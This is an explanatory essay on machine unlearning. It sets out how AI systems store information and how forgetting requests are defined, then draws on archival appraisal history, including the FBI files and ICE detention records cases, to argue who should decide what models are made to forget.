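# Principles for deciding what an AI system should be made to forget

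## How AI systems and archives keep and lose information

Machine unlearning is the branch of AI research that tries to make a trained model lose something it has learned. Since about 2016, researchers and policymakers have looked to it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Copyright owners now also want their work removed from models, safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a toxin, and users want chatbots to forget things they mentioned months ago. A *forgetting request* is any demand or proposal, from inside or outside the developer, that an AI system lose some information or ability.

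Somebody then has to decide whether to grant the request. Archivists have long made similar decisions. Modern governments produce far more records than anyone could keep, and archivists have spent much of the past century working out which ones to destroy, on whose authority and after how long. No established framework applies their methods to AI models, and anyone who wants to borrow them first needs to know how archives and models store information and what it takes to remove it.

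### Where an AI system holds information

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is trained on a huge collection of text, called its training data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. The model then runs on the weights alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells people who ask about their personal data that models do not store text like a database or go back to the training data once training ends. The weights hold patterns drawn from many documents at once, and some of these patterns are very exact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that models also memorise a portion of their training data word for word, or nearly so.

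Besides training data and weights, information sits in the memory stores and search indexes that developers attach to a model. A chatbot may save notes about a user, or look up passages in a company's files, and pass that text to the model with the user's question. Information is also kept in usage logs, which contain the conversations and whatever the developer records about them for safety or debugging.

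Deleting information from one of these places does not delete it from the others. A model's weights are computed during training, so erasing a document from the training data afterwards does not change them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it and will not train future models on it. The chat's data stay in any model that has already trained on them and in any training run already under way. Anthropic can keep conversations that automated systems flag as breaking the rules for longer, up to two years for the text and up to seven years for the safety scores.

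Deleting a ChatGPT conversation may leave behind a separate saved memory made from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any uploaded file that contains it, and disconnect any linked app where it appears, such as an email account. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

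In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this kind of partial success "split forgetting". Their example is an old address that passes from a record into a summary of the user's profile, and then into a cached answer, stored to save time. Deleting the record leaves the address in the cache. In one experiment they review, testers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then tried to extract them. When the testers deleted only the raw messages, the summaries still leaked, with a residue score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores, and only purging every layer, or redacting the secret and leaving a marker in its place, brought them to zero. The experiment shows that summaries can keep information after its source is deleted, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens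 in real products, because the secrets were synthetic and the testers did not check whether later conversations could bring them back.

### Removing information and hiding it

Developers have four main ways to act on a forgetting request that concerns a model.

*Exclusion* means leaving data out before training, so that the model never learns from it. For example, a developer might drop every page of a patients' forum from its collection. Developers already filter their data for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they use hand-written rules or automatic scoring to choose which documents to keep. Exclusion is simple because a dataset, unlike a model, consists of items that developers can find and remove.

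*Retraining* means training the model again from scratch without the *forget set*, the precisely listed training data whose influence the developer wants to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a new text model trained without the pages of one web domain, which therefore cannot have shaped its weights. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people might each request a removal. A developer could handle many requests in a single run, but would have to retrain again as new ones came in.

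*Unlearning*, in the strict sense, means changing a trained model so that it behaves, as nearly as possible, as if it had never seen the forget set. For example, a developer might try to do this by adjusting a model's weights until it completes one novelist's sentences no better than a model that never trained on the novels. This is cheaper than retraining without the forget set, but it is hard to show that it worked.

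*Suppression* means stopping a system from revealing information that its weights still hold, either by training it to refuse or by filtering its inputs and outputs. For example, a filter might block every answer that contains a certain person's home address. ChatGPT's memory has a similar button, "Don't mention this again", which makes the chatbot less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the original source.

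Researchers frequently use "unlearning" both for removing the influence of training data from a model and for suppressing what the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that this confusion has misled policymakers. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. An image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. A person who exercises a legal right to have data deleted may not care what a chatbot tells strangers, in which case filtering its outputs would not address the request. Bogen and colleagues doubt that either kind of method will ever ensure full legal compliance, though they allow that both can help.

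### How archives decide what to destroy

Archives work with records. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020) defines a US federal record, for practical purposes, as recorded information in any format that an agency creates or receives in the course of government business. Emails and receipts for pencils both count.

*Appraisal* is the archivist's judgement of how long a body of records has value, and so whether to keep or destroy it. Archivists have disagreed about who should make that judgement and what value means for about as long as the practice has existed. In the American system, the result goes into a *retention schedule*, an approved list of how long the agency keeps each kind of record and what its *disposition* will be. Disposition is either destruction or permanent transfer to an archive. For example, an agency eventually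 destroys a receipt for pencils but transfers a presidential executive order to the archive.

The National Archives says only 1 to 3 percent of federal records take the second route and are kept permanently. The pseudonymous essayist MetaArchivist explains in *The Two Machines* that agencies mostly dispose of temporary records themselves, on the timetable set by the schedule, and the archive never receives them. The label "temporary" applies to any record that doesn't merit permanent care, including some that are valuable or kept for a very long time.

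Destroying records saves shelf space, prevents confidential information about individuals from being leaked or sold, and makes the remaining records easier to search. Disposal still makes sense despite cheap digital storage and search tools. In 2018 the National Archives held the equivalent of 12.5 billion pages on paper and similar media, plus 795 terabytes of electronic records. It considers the electronic records more fragile because staff must keep checking that they still open and move them to newer formats when they do not.

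One default safeguard for records matters for any comparison with AI. An agency must treat records that no schedule covers as permanent until a schedule exists, and destroying them before then counts as an "unauthorized disposal".

The other safeguard is the *legal hold*, an order or duty to suspend scheduled destruction of records because they may be evidence. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary, under *freeze*, lists litigation, investigation, audit and merger among the occasions for one. The duty can begin before a court is involved. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an American case quoted in the same dictionary, the judge held that a party must suspend its routine destruction of documents as soon as it "reasonably anticipates litigation". AI companies also allow for legal holds. In *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from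 its systems within 30 days, unless it has legal reasons to keep them or has stripped them of identifying details.

### How the two fields met

Jo and Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2019), the best-known attempt to bring archival practice into AI, is about what goes into a dataset and hardly discusses what should be removed from a model. Jo and Gebru criticized machine learning researchers for gathering data by whatever means were convenient, scraping websites in bulk with little thought about where the material came from or whom it left out. They pointed out that archives have mission statements that say what a collection is for, full-time curators who weigh the risks and benefits of taking material in, and codes of ethics with some means of enforcing them. They drew lessons from archives about consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy.

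As one of those lessons, Jo and Gebru advised dataset builders to record everything they add to a dataset or exclude from it, much as archivists document their appraisals. A developer that kept such a record could at least establish what it had excluded and why. Jo and Gebru also acknowledged that many machine learning datasets exist to help a model beat a score on a defined task, whereas curated archives exist to preserve heritage and memory.

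Archival scholars later objected that the list of lessons left out provenance, the idea on which their profession rests. Archivists keep one creator's records together, apart from everyone else's and in the order the creator gave them, because a letter makes sense only if you know who wrote it, why, and what was filed with it. AI researchers usually use "data provenance" in a narrower, more legal sense, to mean tracing a document to whoever holds the rights in it.

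The objection was made about documenting datasets, but it has some force for forgetting too. A training collection mixes fragments from millions of authors and commonly drops their context. Anthropic, for instance, says that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find the data relating to any one of them. Whoever judges a forgetting request may therefore lack both the items in question and the context that would help in judging their value. Ideas have also started to move from AI research to archives. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) announces work by Frances Corry, who studies data stewardship there, on what archives could learn from the way AI researchers now document datasets.

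The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Machine Unlearning* (2023) that for most of history the hard part was getting information recorded at all. Because digital information is now recorded by default, he argues, the hard decision has become what to remove, and he calls the result a "delete culture". Government archivists arguably reached this point earlier, with paper records. Floridi distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable, from blocking it, which makes it inaccessible while it continues to exist.

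His example of deletion comes from the 2018 scandal over the misuse of personal data, after which the UK's data protection regulator ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it held. His example of blocking is the Google Spain case of 2014, in which the European Union's highest court required Google to stop listing results about one man's old financial troubles. The information stayed online, and anyone searching from outside the region, or through software that disguises a user's location, could still find it. Blocking is easy to do and undo because it leaves the information in place, and for the same reason a determined person can get round it.

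Floridi thought that blocking access to information had seemed the only option for chatbots, short of shutting the service down or paying to retrain the model. He reasoned that a chatbot learns from its data without storing them, so there is nothing to erase. This is slightly overstated, given how much text models can memorise. He hoped that unlearning would make real deletion possible, so that a court might one day order a company to make its chatbot unlearn a fact. Bogen and colleagues, writing a year later, were much less hopeful. Floridi also warned that autocrats could use unlearning for censorship, and that developers who expect to remove data cheaply later may take less care over what they collect.

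### A record and a model's trace of it

The comparison with archives fails most seriously over what is destroyed. An archivist may appraise records by the series, but a series consists of separate items, and an agency that shreds a box of files knows afterwards which files are gone. Often no other copy exists, so archivists treat destruction as grave and require permission for it.

Unlike an archive, a model's weights don't store texts as separate items. Whatever a model retains of a text is blended with traces of many others, and nobody can cleanly locate and remove it. Most of the texts usually survive on websites, in libraries or on somebody's hard drive, so removing a published novel from a model does not destroy the novel. Applying archivists' caution about destroying records to models would therefore often overstate the loss to history. Applying their confidence that a destroyed record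 is gone would also mislead, because a developer can be far less sure that a blended trace is gone than an agency can be about a shredded file.

Archival rules fit some parts of an AI system better than others. They fit chat logs and saved memories fairly well, because these are separate items, often with no other copy. They also fit the model as a whole, since a developer that overwrites weights it never released or backed up destroys the only copy of that version.

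## Stating exactly what is to be forgotten

Many forgetting requests do not name a separate item that a developer could find and delete. A demand that a model "forget Stephen King" could mean removing his novels from its training data, stopping it from quoting them, or stopping it from discussing him at all. These changes would take different work and do different damage to the rest of the model, so nobody can judge the request until the person making it says which one they mean.

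### Deleting data and controlling behaviour

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort what researchers call "unlearning" by how people specify the target. The target may be a dataset whose influence the developer tries to delete, or a rule about behaviour, such as never helping to build a bomb. Yoon and colleagues would keep the term "machine unlearning" for deletion, because a list of data defines what deletion means, whereas a rule about behaviour depends on what its author wants.

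Their definition starts with the full training set, *D*, and the forget set, *F*, which is part of *D*. Mathematicians write the remaining data as *D* ∖ *F*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. The definition therefore compares the whole range of models that each procedure might produce, along with their probabilities. Let *R* be a model trained from scratch on *D* ∖ *F*. Let *U* be the model that results from training on all of *D* and then using some method to remove *F*. Unlearning is exact if *U* and *R* have the same probability distribution. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance, τ:

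distance(*U*, *R*) ≤ τ

Researchers can measure the distance in the weights or in the model's answers to a set of prompts. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. It requires that, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ

and that the same holds with *U* and *R* swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

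Whatever distance measure a developer uses, it compares the model with one trained without *F*. A model can therefore pass and still answer questions about the deleted material, because the same facts may appear elsewhere in *D*. A model that refuses all such questions may fail, because the retrained model would have answered some of them.

Correctly deleting training data sometimes changes a model's answers very little. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Only a model trained on that photograph would call the cat a chair, so deleting the photograph changes the answer. Deleting one correctly labelled photograph of a cat does very little, because the model has learned about cats from all the others. Similarly, a developer could delete one person's ordinary forum posts,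 exactly as she asked, and the model's answers might barely change.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of deletion "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. They measure success against a model that never trained on any example of the concept, including those missing from the forget set. In practice, untraining achieves this only if the forget set contains every example in *D*, and developers can rarely find them all. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list failed badly when researchers had found only part of the corruption.

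Yoon and colleagues treat the removal of a concept as a matter of policy, while Triantafillou and colleagues give it a retraining benchmark. This difference matters less than it might seem, because a partial list of examples does not determine the concept. Twenty passages about explosives could represent explosives, chemistry or violence, so a person still has to choose which to remove.

There are reasonable objections to insisting on the retraining benchmark. Retraining is expensive, many people only care what a chatbot tells others, and a retrained model might be worse in some respects, since it may make up answers about facts it has lost. Yoon and colleagues accept these objections. If nobody can retrain, they want the developer to name a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on *F*, or to say plainly that the aim is only to stop disclosure. That seems right.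 For someone deciding on a request, the word matters much less than which of these aims the requester has.

### Facts that follow from other facts

It can be unclear what forgetting even a single fact should include. Suppose a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues ask whether it should also avoid mentioning that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that anyone could infer the fact from two others, that Paris hosts the Élysée Palace and that the palace is the seat of France's government. They count a fact as forgotten only if a capable adversary cannot infer it from the model's answers. They found that, by this standard, the usual tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

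When a fact can be deduced from others, someone has to choose which of those supporting facts to remove along with it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. For example, if Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Xavier is Wyatt Ross's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. A model that must forget that Wyatt is her child must therefore also forget at least one of the other two facts. For more than half of the facts they examined, they found between 6 and 17 different sets of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction without removing any fact unnecessarily. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one set, so with a real family somebody would have to decide whether the model should forget the marriage or the paternity.

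In their tests, four common unlearning methods either left the target fact deducible or destroyed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. The models they tested were small and are now old. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with 100 facts about the world of Harry Potter. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on how well it broke the chains of reasoning that lead back to the forgotten facts, and checked how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

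With one method on the Gemma model, removing only the target facts scored 0.39 and left 93 percent of the nearby answers unchanged. Removing every supporting fact as well raised the score to almost 1 but left only 20 percent unchanged. Wang and colleagues then tried removing just enough supporting facts to break every chain they had found, initially favoring facts the model was least sure of. This scored 0.58 and preserved 84 percent of the nearby answers on Gemma, compared with 0.88 and 89 percent on the Qwen model. They had chosen the target facts with the most supporting chains, so an isolated fact about an obscure person would probably be easier to remove.

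The method in *GONE* (2026) does nearly the reverse, removing the target fact while trying to preserve closely related ones. Either approach could be right, depending on what the requester wants. If she wants a secret to be impossible to work out, leaving related facts in the model could let someone infer it. If she only wants the model to stop stating the secret, removing related facts does needless damage.

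### People, hazards and abilities

Stephen King is a harder case than Paris because there is no single fact to start from. Yoon and colleagues note that forgetting him might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Private people raise the same difficulty, since they appear in other people's data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should include family photographs, or photographs in which the person is only in the background.

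Some information about a person may only be implied by the training data. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between technical experts and data protection regulators, gives the example of a dataset in which one sentence places Lucy at John's house on Saturday and another puts John's house in Washington, DC. Together the sentences reveal which city Lucy will be in, but neither states it. A developer asked to delete Lucy's whereabouts would have to decide which sentence to remove, and John's address might matter to other people.

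A request to remove hazardous knowledge has to specify which parts of a subject the model should forget. A request to forget bomb-making, for example, might cover only step-by-step instructions or all the relevant chemistry. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and removing all of high school chemistry would clearly be too much. How much to remove depends on how dangerous the knowledge is, but the developer can't assess a request that doesn't specify what to remove.

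A model can also gain an ability from data without memorising any of it. Several AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that breaks this rule by training on step-by-step maths solutions from another company's model, and whose own model gets better at maths as a result. If the other company demands removal, the developer could block every question in that dataset, but its model would remain just as good at new problems. Under the formal definition, the developer must also remove whatever part of the improvement a model retrained without the solutions would lack, and should keep any ability the retrained model would still have.

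This result is uncomfortable for developers, who would like to delete the data and keep the skill, but it seems fair if the complaint is that they should never have had the data. The same reasoning applies to poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make the model misbehave later. Deleting the poisoned data should end the misbehaviour, but existing unlearning methods often failed to do that in the experiments Yoon and colleagues review.

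An ability with no particular source is harder to specify. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, the ability to find where objects begin and end in a picture, which may come from a great many training images. There is no natural set of images to leave out, so their definition does not apply. A request to remove such an ability can only be a rule about the model's behavior.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

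As the Spiderman example showed, deleting data may not stop a model from producing something very like it. Bogen and colleagues give three more examples. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce a number that the developer deleted. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their photographs of him. A model might also guess a person's illness by combining what it learned from similar people with details a user types in.

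Blocking certain outputs leaves the data's influence in the model's weights, and it can even require the developer to keep more information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so the wider system must retain something about him even if the model does not.

Bogen and colleagues suspect that people's real concern is often a model's outputs. Somebody who fears that strangers will learn her address mostly needs the chatbot not to reveal it. If she also objects to the developer having used her data, she needs to ask for both remedies.

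### The unit of decision

Archivists usually appraise records by *series* rather than paper by paper. A series is a body of records that an office keeps together because they come from the same activity, such as its travel claims. Nobody could read every claim, and a claim's value depends mostly on the activity behind it. Once an archivist has decided about the series, a clerk can apply the decision to each box without judging it again.

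The nearest equivalent to an archival unit in training data is probably a source, such as one website or one licensed collection. Deciding by source would let a developer treat similar requests alike, although the idea comes from archival practice and is not an established rule in AI. Most requests will concern something smaller or vaguer than a source, and there are five main units to choose from.

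A single *item*, such as one article, fits the formal definition exactly, and a developer can search for it. But copies, quotations and paraphrases of it may survive.

Choosing what to forget by *person* matches data protection law, which gives rights to individuals, but finding everything about a person is difficult. Gray and Smith note that people write the same address in many ways, so a search may miss some instances.

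A *topic* suits hazards, where the danger comes from a body of knowledge rather than any single document. A topic's boundaries are hard to draw, and mistakes can do serious harm. In one example from Gray and Smith's summary, unlearning dangerous information about bioweapons may weaken a model's performance on science in general, or even on essay writing.

Deciding what to forget by *ability* makes most sense when the complaint is about what the model can do, whichever documents taught it. Someone then has to describe the ability well enough to test it on new tasks, because failure on the original examples is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

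Finally, deleting the *whole model* avoids having to draw a boundary inside it. Regulators sometimes seek this when a developer has collected data unlawfully. Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be an extreme response to one person's request, because the model will also have learned from data about thousands of other people.

The best default is probably to forget the smallest unit that meets the requester's purpose, because any larger unit includes material that nobody complained about.

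### A short request form

A developer could turn these points into a form. Suppose a woman wrote 212 posts under her own name on a patients' forum and now wants a chatbot to forget them. She might fill out the form as follows, with the developer helping her identify where the system holds the posts.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What should the system lose? | The 212 posts I wrote on the forum from 2014 to 2017. |
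| What is the unit? | Items. I am not asking for everything about me. |
| Where might the system hold it? | The training data, the weights and the chatbot's search index. |
| Should the developer remove the data's influence, prevent certain outputs, or both? | Both. I never agreed to the training, and I don't want the chatbot to name my illness. |
| Which copies and related facts count? | Copies on other sites and replies that quote me. Leave my 2019 newspaper interview, where I discussed the illness. |
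| What should the model keep? | What it learned about the illness from other members. |
| What would count as success? | It answers as if it had never trained on my posts, and it does not name my illness when someone asks about me. |

Her answers reveal a problem that would have stayed hidden if she had only said "please forget my posts." A model retrained without the posts could still learn about her illness from the interview. To get everything she wants, she needs either a rule about what the model outputs or a longer list of things to delete.

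## Who should make the decision

The woman who wants a chatbot to forget her 212 forum posts cannot remove them from the model herself. Under European data protection law, she has to ask the company that holds the data, and if it refuses, she can complain to a regulator or go to court. The developer is therefore the first to judge her request, and it would also have to pay for the removal. Archivists have argued for a century over the similar question of whether the office that made a record should also decide what happens to it.

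### What archivists have argued

Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, argued in his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) that administrators should choose which of their records to destroy, based on what their office needed for its own business. The First World War had left far more paper than anyone could keep. Jenkinson trusted records because officials had made them to get their work done, without historians in mind. He thought an archivist who picked out the interesting ones would bring his own interests into the evidence and spoil its impartiality. But officials have little reason to keep what only outsiders need, and sometimes have a strong reason to destroy it.

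Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, let officials judge their own needs but wanted trained archivists to judge whether the records mattered to anyone else. He argued that an accountable government should keep some evidence of how it was organised and how it worked, even if nobody had a use for it yet. His approach relies heavily on the archivist's judgement, and in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956) he accepted that the values in records "cannot be reduced to exact standards", so two well-trained archivists might reach different answers.

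The German archivist Hans Booms argued in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972) that archivists should judge records by the values of the society that made them, rather than by their own taste or the needs of the state. The idea is attractive, but people in a modern society disagree about what matters, and studying public opinion gives an archivist only vague guidance about which records to keep. Booms came to accept this, and about twenty years later, in *Überlieferungsbildung*, he looked for society's values in the functions of the offices that made the records, which an archivist can investigate.

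Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that one institution could not decide well alone which records to keep. A publicly funded drug trial, for example, leaves records at a university, a company and a government agency. *Who Controls the Past* (Samuels, 1986) proposed "documentation strategies", in which archivists, the people who make the records and the people who use them plan together how to document an activity, an issue or a place. In *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, Abraham (1991) reviewed twenty years of archival writing and suspected that these plans hardly differed from libraries' existing collecting policies.

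Terry Cook's *Macroappraisal in Theory and Practice* describes the method that he and his colleagues at Canada's national archives introduced in the early 1990s, after staff stopped finding Schellenberg's approach convincing. Archivists first work out which government functions matter most, especially those where the state deals directly with citizens, and only then look at the records. The office that rules on asylum claims would rank well above the one that orders stationery. Archivists can cover a whole government this way, but they may miss a remarkable file in an office that ranks low, and they see citizens mostly through officials' dealings with them.

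More recently, communities have claimed the right to decide about records of their own lives. First Nations in Canada assert ownership, control, access and possession of data about their people, principles known as OCAP. This corrects an imbalance, since for most of archival history outsiders chose what to keep about Indigenous people. But whoever speaks for a community may not share the views of all its members. If the moderators of a patients' forum asked a developer to make its AI system forget everything on the site, some of the patients might disagree.

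Jenkinson's position looks weaker for AI developers than it did for government offices. His officials had at least made the records and understood them, whereas developers mostly train on text that other people wrote for other purposes. Samuels's idea of planning together seems more useful, because many developers train on copies of the same web pages, and the woman gains very little if one chatbot forgets her posts and three others do not.

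### How the United States approves destruction

The American system combines Jenkinson's and Schellenberg's answers, and adds the public. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives* (2021), Judge Amit Mehta sets out the law behind it. There are four steps:

1. The agency drafts a retention schedule and asks for permission to destroy the records it thinks have only temporary value.
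2. An appraiser at the National Archives reviews the draft against the law and the Archives' own appraisal policy, asks for changes, and writes a memo recommending approval or refusal.
3. The National Archives announces the proposed schedule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and the public has 45 days to comment.
4. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, decides whether to approve it. The agency may then destroy the records when the schedule allows.

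Federal law provides no other way to destroy federal records. Until 1970, Congress itself had the final say over disposal schedules.

In principle, the procedure gives each party a job that suits it. The agency knows its records, the appraiser is supposed to be independent, and outsiders can point out uses that neither considered. Two lawsuits show how the procedure can fail.

### The FBI's files

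In 1979, historians, journalists, campaigning groups and people whom the FBI had investigated sued to stop the bureau from destroying its files. The trial judge's ruling, *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (Greene, 1980), found that the National Archives had approved the FBI's plans for thirty years without any of its employees seeing a single FBI file. Some of them testified that they could appraise the files properly without looking at any. Greene found this "wholly incredible". He thought it much likelier that they had not asked to see the files because they knew that J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, never showed them to outsiders.

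In 1946 the Archives let the FBI destroy all closed files in its field offices, on the theory that headquarters held duplicates. Nobody checked, so nobody noticed that the theory was wrong. The field offices usually kept the surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words, and sent only summaries to headquarters. Their files on a subject were typically four or five times as large as those at headquarters.

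The FBI also had something to gain from destroying files. A stronger Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, took effect in February 1975. Within two months the bureau asked to destroy more field office files, and the Archives promptly agreed. Greene did not expect FBI clerks to take much care over documents that made the bureau look bad or might support a legal claim against it.

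The trial judge ordered the FBI to stop destroying its files, and told the Archives and the FBI to write a proper plan. A year later they had done almost nothing, so he set out detailed steps and deadlines. The government appealed, and in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983) agreed with him about the field offices but only partly about the headquarters files. They also held that he could not order archivists to inspect tax returns, grand jury material or electronic surveillance records. The National Archives eventually set up a task force of seventeen people to appraise the FBI's records.

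The government had argued that Congress wrote the records laws only to benefit the government, so private citizens could not use them to sue. The appeal judges disagreed, because the law tells agencies to preserve the information needed to protect people whom their activities directly affect. In *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, Steinwall (1986) thought the case showed that archivists needed to rethink an appraisal philosophy that considered the government's need for evidence before the public's need for information.

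An AI regulator could easily repeat the Archives' mistake. Suppose a developer wants to delete a set of training files and tells the regulator that they duplicate another set. If the regulator only reads the developer's letter, it would be in the same position as the archivists in 1946. It would need to choose a sample of the files without the developer's help and open them itself. When archivists finally inspected FBI files in 1978, they looked at 76 files that FBI staff had picked.

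### The immigration detention records

In October 2015, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) proposed a schedule for how long to keep eleven kinds of records about the immigrants it detains, including files on sexual assaults, deaths and placement in segregation. This time the appraiser did review the schedule, but argued against permanently keeping one kind of record that ICE had offered to preserve, its reviews of detainees' deaths. The appraiser thought they should be kept for about fifty years, and ICE then proposed twenty.

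When the National Archives asked for public comments in 2017, it received about 25,000, of which 23,758 supported a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. It then lengthened several retention periods, including those for the segregation files (from three years to seven) and the sexual assault files (from twenty to twenty-five). It also decided to keep one of two overlapping sets of death reviews permanently. After a second round of comments, it approved the schedule in December 2019.

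Campaigners and historians sued, and in March 2021 Mehta struck down the approval for five of the six kinds of records in dispute. The law required the Archives to consider whether the records were valuable for research. Its appraiser had written that most of them had "little or no research value", without saying why. Two professors at Durham University had sent in a research paper based on documents they had obtained from ICE detention centres, and explained that the schedule would destroy documents of the same kind. The Archives answered that research use would probably be "more contemporary", without giving a basis for that prediction. Mehta noted that some people had once seen little future value in records from the era when the United States barred most Chinese immigrants, but historians now consider those records priceless.

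Mehta let the approval stand for the sixth kind, reports of detainees escaping, because nobody had sent a comment arguing that they were valuable for research. This is a weakness of public comment, since records that no organised group defends can go unnoticed. He sent the other five kinds back to the Archives to decide again and give reasons, but he did not rule that any of the records were worth keeping. A court's job in such a case is to check how an agency reached its decision, not to replace its judgement.

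### Google as a judge

Private companies already decide very large numbers of requests to be forgotten. Since the Google Spain ruling of 2014, Google has had to consider Europeans' requests to stop listing certain pages when somebody searches for their name. By 16 February 2025, it had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had refused to delist 48.7 percent of the 5.9 million addresses it had decided on.

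The rate at which Google delists pages varies with what people ask it to remove. Surfshark's *Overshared online* (2025), an analysis of Google's data by a company that sells privacy software, counts close to 180,000 requests in 2024 and finds that Google delisted more than 60 percent of the web addresses it decided on. For pages of ordinary personal information, such as home addresses, it delisted 99 percent. In Poland, requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that Google approves about half.

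According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, software first sorts removal requests and settles some of the straightforward ones. Trained reviewers, some employed by outside contractors, handle others, and difficult cases go to senior staff and lawyers. Someone whose request fails can ask a data protection authority to review the decision.

These figures show that a company can handle a heavy caseload without giving everyone the same answer, but they don't measure how many of the decisions were right. The procedure also treats the two sides unequally. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reported that, after a Swedish court ruling, Google stopped telling website owners which pages it had delisted. Owners can ask Google to reconsider a delisting, but a newspaper can hardly defend an article if it does not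 know which one was delisted. Google has a good reason for the secrecy, because naming the page could expose the person who made the request, but as a result hardly anybody outside Google argues for keeping the page.

An AI developer would probably be a less neutral judge than Google. Delisting a page costs Google little, and the page stays online, so Google can reverse a mistake. Retraining a model is expensive and unlearning may damage it, so a developer has a reason to refuse good requests or offer a cheap filter instead. But a developer may also want its model to forget something that could be used against the company. Google's record is therefore better evidence that a company can process requests than that it should make the final decision on them.

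### Dividing the decision for AI

Existing law only partly determines who decides what an AI system forgets. The archival cases suggest dividing the remaining decisions among the parties according to what each knows and stands to gain.

The *person concerned* knows best what harm the information does. She should be able to delete her own saved chats without persuading anybody, unless a legal hold applies. Her public forum posts need a joint decision, because other members replied to them and quoted them. She should not be able to remove other people's accounts of her. Google once refused to delist eleven pages for a Bulgarian politician, some of which discussed his allegedly illegal professional practice, because of his current public role, but they would have been delisted if he could have decided alone.

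Only the *developer* knows where its system holds the information and what removing it would involve, so it has to take part in nearly every decision. It can reasonably decide alone what to leave out of a future model, because leaving out a web page does not destroy the page. But some requests involve records of its own conduct, such as chat logs that might show its chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself, or old training files that might show it used pirated books. In those cases the developer, like the FBI, has a conflict of interest, and someone else should have to approve the deletion.

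A *rights holder*, such as a publisher, knows which works it owns and whom it has licensed. It may want those works removed to protect them, but also to raise the price of a licence or hold back a competitor. It should help the developer list the works in the forget set, but it should not decide whether the model may discuss or criticise them, because copyright does not give a novelist control over what people say about her novels.

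A *regulator* sees complaints about many companies and can demand access that a single complainant could never get, which makes it the closest equivalent to the National Archives' appraiser. But its incentives could also lead it to remove too much, because the public is more likely to blame it for a harm that happened than for useful knowledge that quietly disappeared. The ICE case suggests that it should publish its reasons and answer people who object.

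Courts can make a company answer questions under oath and preserve evidence. They should have the final word on what the law requires. But they act only when somebody sues, and judges have no special skill in predicting which information will matter in fifty years.

The *state* here means police forces, ministries and security services, not independent regulators. These bodies may know of threats they cannot describe in public, such as a new way to make a weapon, so developers should listen to them. But they also benefit when people forget their failures. A government should never be able to decide alone that a model must forget criticism of it, since that would be censorship.

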